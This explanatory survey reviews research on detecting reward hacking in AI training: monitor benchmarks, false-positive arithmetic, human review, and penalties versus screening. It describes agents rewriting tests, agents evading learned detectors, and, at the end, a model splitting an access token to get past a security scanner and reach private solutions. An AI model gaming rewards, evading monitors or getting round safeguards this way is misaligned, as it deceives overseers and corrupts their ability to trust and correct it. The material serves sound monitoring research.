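The log-ratios of individual replies are more useful than their average. In the example, the greeting gives an ordinary reply a log-ratio of 3.0, while a reply with dangerous advice has one of about 7.5. The log-ratios of real replies vary much more, especially when the replies are long, so the two kinds would be harder to tell apart. Still, a team is more likely to find the dangerous advice by reading the replies with the highest log-ratios than by tracking the mean, provided that it samples enough prompts, including ones chosen for their risk.

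## Reading trajectories with language-model monitors

A training run produces far more suspicious replies than the few hundred a person can read, and the record of one tool-using agent can be longer than a novel. Engineers therefore use another language model to read the trajectories and judge whether the agent cheated. Unlike a distance between action distributions, this kind of monitor needs no trusted policy and can explain what it flagged. Published results range from nearly perfect detection to worse than chance, and much of the difference seems to come from how researchers set up the test.

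### What a monitor reads and what it returns

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. Its trajectory contains the instruction, the commands it ran, the output of those commands and often some written reasoning before each command. An engineer can also give the monitor two things from outside the trajectory, the grader's code and a record of the outcome. Each item helps with a different question:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
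|---|---|
| Task instruction | What did the task require and forbid? |
| Commands and their output | What did the agent do? |
| Written reasoning | Why did it do that? |
| Grader's code | Could the action have affected the reward? |
| Outcome record | Did it affect the reward? |

For example, suppose the agent edits a test file. The edit may have earned the reward if the grader runs that file, but it couldn't have affected the reward if the grader runs its own fresh copy of the tests. The agent's commands look the same in both cases.

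Monitors also differ in what they return. Some give the whole run a suspicion score, which is enough to decide whether to discard it. Others identify which commands exploited the environment, which an engineer needs to know to repair it, or when in training the hacking began, which a team needs to know to choose a checkpoint. Researchers evaluate these three outputs differently, so the results are not directly comparable.

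### Scoring one trajectory at a time

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest comparison of monitors. It puts eleven public datasets, with 92,761 records in all, into a common format and tests six language models on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. Each model, with no special training, reads a task and a response and gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the response is reward hacking.

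Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns. MALT comes from the evaluation organisation METR. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which its provider withdrew before it could judge MALT. In the last three columns, a response counts as flagged if its score is above 50.

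| Monitor | AUROC, all data pooled | False-positive rate | Accuracy, other four datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The first four models lose 11 to 16 points of accuracy on the tool-using agents, mostly because the share of hacks they catch falls by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano instead flags more than a third of the honest responses, because its scores are widely spread and tend to be too high.

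The pooled figures mostly reflect the easier data. Two datasets of fairly short tasks supply 73% of the responses, while MALT and TRACE supply 19%. Quan and colleagues also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. The counts for each dataset show that all 153 excluded responses came from MALT, which lost more than a quarter of its runs. If the longest runs are also the hardest to judge, the true drop is larger than the table shows.

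The comparison can't show whether tool use itself caused the drop, because the datasets also differ in length, the kinds of hack they contain, how researchers obtained the hacks and who labelled them.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The same four models correctly classified at least 98% of the examples of reward tampering, in which the agent rewrites the code that checks its answer. They correctly classified only 54% to 72% of the examples in which the agent interfered with the surrounding software, such as by changing a time limit, although this category had at most 43 examples.

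### Judging a group of trajectories together

Reward hacking can be easier to see next to honest work on similar tasks. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with TRACE, a dataset of 517 software-work trajectories, 268 with a hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth. The researchers deliberately made the dataset hard by asking the model for subtle hacks and for honest runs that take some effort to recognise as honest.

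Each monitor judged trajectories either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best one, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% in groups. The paper defines this score as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest runs, though it also calls it a detection rate and at one point describes the 63% as the share of hacks found. Random guessing would score about 50% on a mixture like TRACE's, so GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on single trajectories.

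Quan and colleagues did better on the same 517 trajectories, so that result seems to depend on the set-up as well as the data. Of their models with complete coverage, the most accurate was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was right on 82.5% of the combined MALT and TRACE runs. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right on about 68% of TRACE, which implies a macro F1 of at least 63%. A model reading one trajectory at a time therefore did at least as well as GPT-5.2 with groups. The two teams used different prompts and settings, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

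The benefit of grouping is clearer within the experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, and detection improved further when more of the attempts in a group were free of hacks. Many training methods already sample several attempts at each task, so groups are easy to form. But once a hack has spread during training, most attempts in a group will contain it, which could make it harder to detect. A team could add older, verified runs to each group to keep some contrast.

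Grouping helped especially with the hacks that were hardest for models to recognise, which require understanding what the code is for. Models were better at recognising hacks from the form of the code, while human reviewers handled both kinds well.

### With and without the agent's reasoning

Agents sometimes state in their reasoning that they plan to get around a test. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor depends on such statements. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and added an instruction to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they had 331 tasks with confirmed hacks. The second round produced 3,632 hacked trajectories. The most common hack, found in 2,243 of them, was a solution that passed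 the tests but did no real work.

GPT-5.4 then gave each trajectory a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It scored three versions of the hacked runs, and the researchers compared each version with 2,352 ordinary successful runs.

| Version of the hacked runs | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
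| Reasoning and commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

AUROC falls only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of hacks missed at a 5% false-positive rate rises from 18% to 56%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that flag far more honest runs than anyone could review. For a team that can tolerate only a few false alarms, the detection rate at an acceptable false-positive rate is more useful.

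The ordinary runs have exactly the same average suspicion, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, so Bercovich and colleagues apparently left the reasoning in them. If so, the last row compares hacked runs without reasoning to ordinary runs with it. In practice, a monitor that is not given reasoning would lack it for ordinary runs too, and those runs might look more or less suspicious without it.

The agents in the hacked runs also had instructions to look for hacks, while those in the ordinary runs did not. The monitor may therefore have partly detected that an agent was searching for weaknesses, whether or not it exploited one. The reported scores leave out 1,216 runs in the dataset that would allow a stricter comparison, in which agents had the hacking instruction but solved the task properly.

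Removing the reasoning lowered AUROC more for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 0.96 to 0.88) than for those by GPT-5.4 (from 0.98 to 0.95). GPT-5.4 was also the monitor and may be better at interpreting trajectories written in its own style, but the experiment did not include a second monitor to test this.

Seeing the agent's reasoning doesn't help every monitor. When Quan and colleagues removed it from the responses, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen Flash, stayed at 0.816 for GPT-5 Nano and rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. The results for the first two models come from a sample of 800 responses, and those for Qwen3.5-4B come from 4,988. The small model may have struggled with the extra text or believed the agent's justifications, but the study tested neither explanation. All three models did worse with the reasoning alone than with the full transcript, with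 AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66.

Another way to shorten a long transcript is to have a model quote the most suspicious passages and then score only those. When Qwen Flash did both, AUROC was 0.958, close to its result on full transcripts. When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages and Qwen Flash scored them, AUROC fell to 0.879, so using a weaker model to choose the passages can make the monitor much less accurate.

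### Finding the commands that did it

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can identify the exact commands that are part of a hack. Its 169 trajectories come from agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach the best possible score. The trajectories have a median of 264 commands and about a million characters, and typically only one command is part of a hack.

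Agents rarely hacked when the instruction forbade it, so most of the hacks are artificial. To make 128 of the trajectories, a language model inserted hacking commands into real runs and changed the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The other 41 trajectories contain hacks that agents carried out by themselves.

The monitor reads numbered commands and returns the numbers of those it flags as hacking. Precision, recall and F1 are based on commands rather than runs, so recall is the share of hacking commands that the monitor flags. Li and colleagues computed all three metrics for each trajectory and averaged each one across trajectories.

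| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

(Three other models scored between 39% and 52.5%.)

An F1 of 65% is better than it sounds. If a monitor returns the one hacking command along with two innocent ones, its F1 for that run is only 50%, but an engineer only has to read three commands instead of 264. But every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor flags a trajectory that contains none. The natural hacks may also be easier to find than usual, because people checked only the candidates that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, and any hack it missed was left out of the benchmark.

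### Finding when the hacking began

Some reward hacks can't be detected from a single response. If a policy learns that its judge rewards self-praise, one self-praising response may look normal, and a monitor can tell that the habit is new only by comparing it with earlier responses.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a monitor can tell when such a change happens, using its testbed with planted biases. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with one planted feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They knew the score without the bonus, so they could locate the onset of hacking. They defined the onset as the first training step at which the bonus had opened a gap between the two scores and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They applied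 this definition with twelve pairs of thresholds, took the most frequent result as the reference onset and kept the full range as an interval. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs.

Their detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It has access to the rubric and each step's prompts, responses and scores, but not to the planted bias or the scores without that bias. It compares early and late responses, proposes what has changed, counts how often the new feature appears and narrows down when its frequency began rising quickly. The researchers compared RHDA with a simpler monitor that judges each step separately.

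| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medicine, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Medicine, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

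RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the format run, where the hack grew slowly, though RHDA's estimate of step 383 still falls within the interval. Claude Code, a general coding agent, detected the hacking in all six runs but estimated its onset less accurately. With Claude Opus as its model, it placed the onset in the format run at step 121.

Giving the step-by-step monitor the training score did not help, because the monitor still lacked a comparison across time. It missed the same three runs, and its total error on the other three grew from 217 steps to 300.

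The evidence is limited to written responses from one small model, with one planted bias per run. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred. An agent that uses tools may change its behaviour in many ways as it improves, which would give RHDA more false leads.

### A monitor that did worse than chance

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result in *BenchShield*. They collected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory, and 314 were labelled as reward hacking. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 was given the task, the trajectory and the outcome, and asked for a yes-or-no label with reasons. Its label was correct 36.4% of the time. When the majority label from three attempts was used, it missed 65% of the reward-hacking runs and flagged 62.5% of the others.

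The paper describes the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking trajectories. This probably means 40 of each, because 65% is 26 out of 40 and 62.5% is 25 out of 40, and no split of 40 trajectories into two groups produces both rates.

The monitor flagged 35% of the hacked runs and 62.5% of the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal, but a monitor with no useful information would flag both kinds of run about equally often. With 40 runs of each kind, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time if the runs are independent, which they may not be because they come from 26 tasks. The monitor was probably responding to something in the trajectories that was more common in the honest runs, and missing information does not explain that.

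The full BenchShield system did much better. It records events that a transcript can leave out, such as which files the grader received and where the reward came from. Six language-model auditors then examine separate parts of the evidence, and the system can decline to give a verdict. It reached 96% accuracy on the runs for which it gave one:

| Kind of run | Runs | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
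|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, no weakness exposed | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a task with a weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed hack | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

If a missing verdict counts as a failure, the accuracy is 84%. Excluding the reference solutions, which involve no agent behaviour to judge, lowers it to 79%, still far above 36.4%.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in where their hacked and honest runs came from:

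| Benchmark | Hacked runs | Honest runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-Detect (Quan and colleagues) | Six datasets, mostly short tasks | From the same datasets | AUROC 0.82–0.96 |
| Terminal Wrench (Bercovich and colleagues) | Agents with instructions to find hacks | Agents without those instructions | AUROC 0.97 |
| TRACE (Deshpande and colleagues) | Written to be subtle | Written to need close reading | Macro F1 45% singly, 63% in groups |
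| HackBench (Li and colleagues) | Mostly inserted into real runs | None | F1 65% |
| BenchShield (Zheng and colleagues) | Public agent runs, labelled by people | Public agent runs, labelled by people | Accuracy 36% |

A weak monitor is the least likely explanation for BenchShield's result, because Claude Opus 5 was the best of eight models on HackBench and much smaller models did well on RH-Detect.

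If Terminal Wrench's results generalise, missing reasoning can't explain it either. The monitor there still reached an AUROC of 0.92 with all reasoning removed, so a monitor can often recognise a hack from the commands and their output.

Zheng and colleagues favour missing infrastructure evidence as the explanation for the gap between 36% and 96%. Such evidence surely matters for some runs, such as the one where an agent edits a test file that the grader may or may not use. But the sample, the evidence, the number of auditors, the questions they answer and the option to give no verdict all change between the two figures. The paper also describes two hacks that its structural checks could not attribute to the agent. In both, an auditor reached the right verdict by reading the files the agent wrote for submission and its edit history. A transcript normally contains those edits, so a monitor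 without infrastructure records could have found the same evidence.

It is reasonable to guess that giving a monitor the grader's code helps, but none of these studies tested this directly by giving one monitor the same agent runs with and without the code.

BenchShield's definition of reward hacking may explain many of the misses. It includes failed attempts to cheat, and a monitor shown a failed attempt and a reward of zero could reasonably label the run as free of reward hacking. In one case, an agent used a management service inside its sandbox to place its answer in a folder it had no permission to write to. The grader rejected the file and gave zero reward, but BenchShield still counts the run as a violation. Such attempts are common in the data. For 43% of the exploits, the condition that made the exploit possible fit none of the annotators' categories, and about half of the annotators'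 notes on these exploits describe an attempt that relied on something the grader ignored. Terminal Wrench puts attempts that earned no reward in a separate group and excludes them from its detection test.

This would not explain why the monitor flagged so many honest runs, but the choice of runs might. If the honest runs were included because somebody had already found them suspicious, they would contain many false leads, such as an agent that looked at a forbidden file and then solved the task properly. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they drew the sample, so this is conjecture.

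A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could run the RH-Detect prompt on the BenchShield trajectories, with and without the grader's code, and score the answers twice, once counting every attempt as a hack and once counting only attempts that affected the reward.

### Setting up a monitor

A team should first decide what the monitor should look for. The monitor can check whether the agent tried to get reward in a forbidden way, which is evidence about the agent's tendencies. It can separately check whether a forbidden action affected the reward, which determines whether a training reward is valid. The prompt should also list what the task allows, because reading a reference file may be cheating in one task and part of the work in another.

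The monitor should normally receive the agent's reasoning, since this helped the strongest monitors. But a team should also score a labelled sample without the reasoning. If detection drops sharply, the monitor depends on agents stating in their reasoning what they do, and it may fail on a policy that writes less or makes its actions sound more innocent. Training a policy against the monitor can cause this change. The same test may show that a small monitor works better without the reasoning.

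There is a good case for giving the monitor the grader's code and the outcome, although this has not been tested directly. Without them, the monitor has to guess whether an edited file mattered. Because the grader may be faulty, the prompt should make clear that passing the tests does not prove the task was solved. Engineers can also record which files the grader read and where the reward came from. BenchShield checks such records in under two minutes without a language model, while its full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

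Better isolation leaves less for the monitor to catch. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment would fix 82% to 95% of the task packages exposed to four kinds of weakness, including access to hidden answers and control over the grader's files. No isolation method they examined helped when the grader treated a crash as a pass or when its tests were too weak, so a monitor is most useful in those cases.

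If a trajectory is too long for a monitor to read in one piece, the team has to leave parts out or split it. In the BenchShield collection, the median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. The agents usually did legitimate work before that. A monitor that reads only the opening would miss many hacks, and one that reads only the final answer may find nothing unusual. Splitting the run into overlapping sections covers everything, but a hack whose steps are far apart may look harmless in each section.

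Researchers should report results separately for each source of data. A monitor that recognises which dataset a run comes from, but can't tell hacked runs from honest ones, might give every run in dataset A a score of 80 and every run in dataset B a score of 20. If A has 90 hacked and 10 honest runs, and B has 10 hacked and 90 honest, the AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.90 when the two are pooled. RH-Detect mostly avoids this problem because its datasets contain similar numbers of hacked and honest responses. Qwen Flash has an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data and 0.943 when averaged over the six datasets. A company that combines runs from a heavily hacked environment with runs from a clean one could be badly misled about how well its monitor detects hacking.

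The same applies to a monitor trained on labelled examples. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of their datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one dataset, School of Reward Hacks. The trained monitor was also more confident in some of its mistakes. Training on written responses gave an AUROC of 0.997 on other written responses from the same datasets, but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions. A team that trains its own monitor should therefore keep at least one whole environment out of the training data for testing, because a monitor tested on a random split of runs from familiar environments can look almost perfect.

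## Acting on a flag: thresholds, human review and training against the monitor

When hacks are rare, most flags are false, even with a good monitor. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 trajectories during training, 1% of them contain a hack, and the monitor performs like the one in Terminal Wrench. That monitor caught 82.35% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 44% after Bercovich and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning.

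| | With the agent's reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged, of 1,000 | 824 | 440 |
| Acceptable trajectories flagged, of 99,000 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 14% | 8% |
| Hacks missed | 176 | 560 |

Even in the better case, six out of seven flags are false. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 24 working weeks to read them all.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows what would help:

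$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\text{hacks}}{\text{acceptable runs}} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.8235}{0.05} \approx \frac{1}{6}$$

The team can't choose the first fraction, but it can improve the second by having another reader check the flags before a person does. If that reader passes on 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, about 740 hacks and 495 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 60%. The gain is smaller if both readers make the same mistakes.

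Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but also adds false alarms. If a lower threshold raises detection to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the team gets 76 more hacks and 4,950 more false alarms, so only 1.5% of the additional flags are real. Reviewers who read them will find hacks hardly more often than if they read trajectories at random, even though 8% of all flags are still real. A team choosing a threshold should therefore look at the precision of the flags that the last change added.

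### Why people should also read a random sample

The number of flags falls when a policy stops hacking, and also when it starts hacking in ways that the monitor misses. To tell these cases apart, people have to read some trajectories regardless of their scores.

If a share $p$ of trajectories contain a hack, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%, the sample must satisfy

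$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 299 trajectories at a rate of 1% and 2,995 at a rate of 0.1%. For small rates, $3/p$ is close enough.

These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every hack they read. If they recognise only half, the sample needed for a 1% rate grows to 598. Even if they recognise every hack, finding none in 299 trajectories only makes a rate of 1% or more unlikely. The rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 500 hacks in the full set.

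The team can measure what the monitor misses by sampling from the unflagged trajectories. In the example, 176 of about 94,200 unflagged trajectories contain a hack, a rate of 0.19%, so the team would need to sample about 1,600 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one hack.

Reviewers can read the flagged and random trajectories mixed together, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a reviewer who has learned that most flags are false may start to dismiss them and read the unflagged trajectories less carefully. For each confirmed hack, the reviewer should record which fault the agent exploited, because the best response depends on it.

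### Five responses to a confirmed hack

| Response | Effect on the policy | Effect on the monitor's later value |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the reward | This hack no longer pays | Small, because the reward does not depend on the monitor |
| Discard the trajectory | It learns nothing from this run | Hacks that the monitor misses still earn reward |
| Penalise the trajectory | It learns to avoid what the monitor flags | Avoiding the flag now earns reward |
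| Stop the run | It stops learning | Small, unless the team keeps restarting until the flags stop |
| Withhold release | Users do not receive it | Small for this policy, but the choice between policies now depends on the monitor |

Repairing the reward is the best response when the fault is known and fixable, but it doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. A policy that has learned to overwrite tests may keep doing so for a while after this stops earning reward, so the team may need to return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began.

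Discarding every confirmed hack doesn't punish the policy, but it does change which hacks the policy learns from. In the example, it removes 824 of the 1,000 hacks and leaves the 176 that the monitor missed, which still earn reward.

Stopping and restarting a run can also select for hacking that the monitor misses. Suppose 50% of training runs produce hacking that the monitor detects, 20% produce hacking that it misses and 30% produce none. A team that restarts with a new random seed until a run has no flags will end up with undetected hacking 40% of the time ($20/(20+30)$), even though no policy was trained on the monitor's score. Changing the faulty task before restarting reduces this risk, because the next run then differs in more than its random seed.

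In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It did so because its own agents had carried out a break-in and an upcoming model had shown signs of dangerous hacking skills. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

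### A perfect detector, until an agent trained against it

Uesato and colleagues tested a penalty in REALab, the simulated world where agents can push the blocks that carry their feedback. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled trajectories from standard agents, which tampered often, and from agents whose reward did not pass through the blocks. The network detected every episode with tampering from a standard agent it had not seen before.

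They then trained a new agent whose reward included a penalty from this detector. The penalty grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed 0.5, so that the agent couldn't incur one penalty and then tamper freely.

The new agent still learned to tamper, though later in training than the standard agents. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and the detector missed it in 46% of all episodes. The detector had missed no tampering before but now missed more than half, so a team using it to measure tampering would have counted it in about 38% of episodes. The standard agents moved one block straight to where they wanted it. The new agent alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, which was presumably unlike the tampering in the detector's training data.

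The detector failed to reduce tampering, but there is no good evidence that it increased it. The tampering rate was 84% with the detector and 78% for standard agents without one, but standard agents differed by 20 percentage points between random seeds.

The same penalty worked better on an agent with secure reward, which gained nothing by tampering. Its tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%, while its return dropped by 0.4 points out of 14.8. This suggests that a penalty can discourage accidental tampering but may fail when tampering earns a lot of reward. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest using detectors in addition to decoupled approval.

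### Penalties and screening on a small language model

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the research training programme MATS, compared several responses to reward hacking by the language model Qwen3-4B. The model wrote solutions to 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt named `run_tests()` as the function that would evaluate the solution, but left out the loophole, which was that the model could write its own version to replace the real one.

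A response counted as hacking if it passed the model's own tests but not the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 80 to 100 training steps, the model had found the loophole in every run without an intervention. At the end of training, these models hacked 79% of test problems. They solved another 14% correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracted as many points from a flagged response as a correct solution earned. Screening removed flagged responses from the update, so the policy learned nothing from them. The researchers ran each combination of monitor and method with three random seeds.

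| Monitor | Its accuracy during training | Result with the penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check using the real tests | 100% | About 0% of answers hacked | 0.9% of answers hacked |
| Probe | 80% (penalty runs) | 0% of answers hacked | One run of three learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two runs of three learned to hack |

(The probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity instead of its text.)

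Hacking gradually emerged even when screening used the exact check. The check flagged only successful hacks, so responses that solved the problem and also replaced the tests still earned full reward. The policy therefore kept learning to replace the tests, which was a hack when it couldn't solve the problem. This did not happen in practice with the penalty, probably because it pushed the policy away from replacing the tests.

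The researchers also degraded the exact check by flipping some of its verdicts. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across the three. Across all five monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally good, screening would do at least this much worse by chance about one time in six, so the experiment suggests that penalties work better but doesn't establish it.

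The probe was less accurate than the check with 10% of its verdicts flipped, yet its penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. Accuracy combines missed hacks and false alarms, which have different effects. The judge was right only about half the time, but it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks, which was enough to keep hacking low when combined with a penalty. Its many false alarms hurt learning. With either method, models trained with the judge learned significantly less about programming than models trained with the probe or the exact check.

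Models trained with more accurate monitors tended to program better at the end of training, with correlations of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags an honest response, screening only wastes that response, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid what it contained.

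With the exact check, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it, but they suggest that a model may try to define its own tests even when this gains nothing, and that discouraging this helps.

A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a second environment of medical conversations in which part of the reward favours flattery. Its abstract again reports that the best interventions matched training without a loophole, but that imperfect monitors and differences between runs remained a problem.

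### How large a penalty has to be

The failed penalty run shows how a mostly accurate monitor can leave hacking profitable. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The monitor flagged 90% of hacks, and a penalty of 3 left those with 0.5 points. The other 10% kept all 3.5 points, so the average hack earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong solution earned only 0.5, or 0.2 on average if the monitor also wrongly penalised 10% of such solutions. Hacking was therefore the better choice on problems the policy could not solve.

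For a general rule, let $R$ be the extra reward for a successful hack over an honest failure, $P$ the penalty, $r$ the share of hacks that the monitor flags and $f$ its false-positive rate. Hacking pays less than failing honestly when $R - rP < -fP$, which means

$$P > \frac{R}{r - f}$$

With $R = 3$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the penalty must exceed 3.75. The researchers suggest 4, which would have been just enough. If the monitor classified only 70% of both hacks and honest work correctly, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5, and honest responses would lose more than 2.25 points each on average. If $r$ is no larger than $f$, no penalty is large enough.

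This rule does not predict the outcome of individual runs. With the 70%-accurate monitor, the penalty of 3 was even further below the required level, but no run exceeded 20% hacking. Hacking has to begin before it can spread, and in the failed run the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, which briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all responses. Whether this happens in any of the three seeds per setting is partly luck.

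The rule also treats $r$ as fixed, although in REALab the agent's training drove it down from 100% to about 45%.

### Signs of evasion

In *Steering RL Training*, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of runs where the policy learned to hack, and changed little in the other runs. Such a fall could mean that the policy had learned to evade the monitor or that the mix of responses had changed.

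One run with the judge and screening shows a plausible way for longer responses to help hacking spread. The judge was less accurate on long responses, and in this run the responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in any other run. The judge began to flag almost everything, which left the policy very few responses to learn from. Nearly all of these were hacks, so the policy quickly learned to hack. Nobody has shown that the responses grew because their length helped hacking spread.

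In a run with the probe, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the hacks that the probe caught with those it missed. Claude reported that the missed hacks had more code comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers treat this as a lead because they did not test whether adding such comments makes the probe miss hacks.

According to *Steering RL Training*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn to evade a monitor of their written reasoning when training penalises what the monitor flags.

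### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. Developers train the model with a prompt that permits or even requests the hack, then remove the prompt after training. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked, not as a general habit. One prompt in the comparison described the exercise as a search for weaknesses in the environment and told the model to exploit any it found. Another described the exact loophole.

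The protection was modest and varied greatly between runs. Some rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model to pass the tests and explained the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most. A team would have to know the loophole to write that prompt, so it could close the loophole instead.

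Earlier work at Anthropic had used inoculation for a different purpose, to stop hacking in training from leading to misconduct in other situations. The Qwen experiment did not measure that, so its weak results aren't evidence against this use.

### Whether to train on the monitor at all

Without an intervention, the Qwen model went from almost never hacking to hacking most test problems. *Steering RL Training* also cites evidence that models which learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more broadly. A team that keeps its monitor out of training and can't repair the fault has to stop the run or accept the hacking and the risk of broader misalignment. Penalties prevented the hacking in most runs, and those based on the exact check did so without reducing performance.

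However, if a monitor that affects the reward stops raising flags, the team doesn't know whether the hacking has stopped too. REALab shows how far a monitor's flags and the actual hacking can diverge. An agent that evades detection may be harder to correct than one that hacks openly, because nobody knows it needs correcting.

The strength of this objection depends on what the penalty is based on. The exact check ran the real tests, so better wording or longer answers could not change its result. The REALab detector and the Claude judge relied on learned signs of hacking, and a policy can change those signs while still hacking. Penalties are therefore safest when they depend on a fact the agent can't alter, such as whether its patch works in a fresh copy of the task. But an engineer who has such a check could often build it into the grader, which would repair the reward itself.

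For hacks that only a learned monitor can recognise, a reasonable compromise is to use two monitors. The first is allowed to affect training. The second uses different evidence, never affects the reward, and serves the same purpose as held-out approval. Suppose both flag 5% of trajectories at first, and after a penalty the first flags 1% while the second still flags 5%. The policy has then probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags without changing what it does. If both rates fall to 1%, hacking has probably declined, but the policy may have found a method that evades both monitors, so people still need to read the random sample. No study described here has tested this arrangement.

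### OpenAI's move from single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which checks on individual actions failed. The company had given some employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning and comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

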